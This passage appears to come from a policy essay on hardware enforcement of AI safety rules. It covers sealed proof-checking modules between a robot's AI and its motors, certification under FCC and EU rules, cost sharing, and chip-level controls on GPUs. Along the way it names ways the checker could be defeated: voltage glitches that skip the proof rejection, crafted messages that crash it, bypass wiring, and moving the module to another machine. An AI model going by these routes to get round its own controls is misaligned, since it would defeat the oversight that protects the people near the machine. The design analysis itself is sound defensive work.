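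Separate security chips don't remove this dependence. The FCC includes trusted platform modules, chips that create keys and verify signatures, among the parts that may contain hidden vulnerabilities or backdoors. Its component rule is based on which company made such a part, so an approved company's chip can still have a serious flaw.

Examiners of finished machines would need some evidence about the chip, but they would not have to produce it themselves. A robot maker could choose a tamper-resistant chip assessed under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the robot's examiner could rely on that assessment if it covered the functions the checker needs.

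Dependence also runs the other way, because a protected checker inside a chip cannot stop a current that reaches the motor through another wire.

### A checker module approved once

An intermediate design would put the checker in a module, a small sealed unit that machine makers buy and install. The module would contain a tamper-resistant chip, the proof-checking program and a secret key. It would receive a proposed action and its proof from the machine's AI, along with signed sensor readings. If the proof was valid, the module would send a signed command to the motor drive. An authority would approve the module once, and many manufacturers could then build it into their machines.

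Radio transmitters can already be approved as components. Section 15.212 of the FCC's rules requires a modular transmitter to have its own shielding, its own power regulation and buffered data inputs, and the laboratory tests it outside any product. These conditions keep the radio within its limits whatever product surrounds it. A robot maker who follows the installation instructions therefore doesn't have to certify the transmitter again, but still has to make sure that the complete product complies.

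A checker module would need similar protection from its surroundings. It would need regulated power because a brief drop in voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects a false proof. Its inputs would have to tolerate any message the AI sends, including one designed to crash the checker. The module would also need an enclosure that detects tampering, in place of a radio shield.

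The scope of such an approval could follow the distinction in EU vehicle law between components and separate technical units. An authority can approve a component independently of any vehicle, but it can approve a separate technical unit only for use in specified types of vehicle. A module that checks proofs against any suitable specification could count as a component. One with a built-in rule about stopping distances would be more like a separate technical unit, because the rule might be wrong for a heavier robot.

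#### Telling the module about the machine

A machine profile could give the module the information that a bare chip lacks. The profile would be a short file listing facts such as the motor's pole count, the braking rate and the largest sensor error. The manufacturer would write it, an examiner would compare it with the real machine and sign it, and the module would reject any profile without that signature.

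An owner might move the module to another machine whose profile would not justify the same commands. To prevent this, the manufacturer could pair the module with the motor drive, so that each accepts messages only from the other. Repairers would then need an authorised way to pair new parts, or a broken drive could make the whole robot useless.

The module could also help with old and home-built machines. The owner of an old robot could insert it between the controller and the motor drive if the two use a standard connection, but would also have to replace a drive that accepts unsigned commands. An amateur builder could buy the module and apply for individual approval, as people who build their own cars do.

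#### What it saves

Let M be the cost of examining the checker, R the cost of examining the rest of each machine, and N the number of machine designs. If every manufacturer develops its own checker, the total cost is

N(M + R)

With one shared module, it is

M + NR

At the evaluation rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code, a 300-line checker costs $300,000 to examine. If the rest of each machine costs $50,000 to examine and there are 200 designs, examining the checker once instead of once per design cuts the total from $70 million to $10.3 million. The tamper-resistant chip and the software around the checker would also need examining, which would raise M, the cost of examining the shared part, and increase the saving from sharing it.

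Nearly all of the remaining $10.3 million is for examining whole machines. Even when manufacturers share the module, the examiner still has to check each design for bypasses, test the sensors where the manufacturer has mounted them, confirm that the machine profile is accurate, and test what happens when the module rejects a command. The factory also has to keep building machines that match the sample.

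#### What could go wrong with a shared module

A flaw in the module would affect every machine that uses it. If all 200 designs shared one module, an authority that withdrew the module's approval might have to stop all of them. If the designs were split evenly among four competing modules, it would stop about 50, but it would have to examine four modules instead of one. On the figures above, the three extra examinations would cost $900,000, which seems a reasonable price for not depending on a single supplier.

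Competing modules protect against a shared flaw only if they use different chips. Four suppliers could all buy the same chip, as manufacturers often do, and a flaw in its start-up program would then affect all four. The authority should require at least two independent chips among the approved modules. It should also require a common connection to the motor drive, so that a manufacturer can change suppliers without redesigning the robot. Otherwise buyers could have as little choice as hauliers have with tachographs.

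### Where each route has the advantage

Chip-level enforcement is most convincing for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. A rule for AI companies does little to control modified open models, but a GPU that ran only programs that came with a proof would apply the same rule to every user. Tegmark and Omohundro add that control over GPUs and their supply chain could limit how fast the most advanced AI develops, which no rule about robots could do.

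Old AI chips are also less of a problem than old factory controllers if owners replace them every few years to stay competitive. The case for chip-level enforcement depends on a small number of chip designers, cooperation among the countries that host them, and a specification about computation that a chip can check. Location checks meet the first two conditions reasonably well and don't need the third. No one can yet prove that a large AI system is safe to run, so for now regulators could require GPUs to enforce only simpler rules, such as the need for a valid licence.

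For a vehicle, an industrial controller or a DNA synthesizer, enforcement works better on the finished machine than in the chip, because the danger depends on the motors, chemicals and people around the chip, which an examiner can assess. Type approval works best when there are few dangerous models and they are hard to build at home. DNA synthesizers meet both conditions better than most machines.

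Neither type approval nor chip-level enforcement would work well for small drones, because amateurs can build them from ordinary parts, including cheap microcontrollers that many countries can make. An enforcement module could make factory-built drones safer, but someone planning an attack could build a drone without one.
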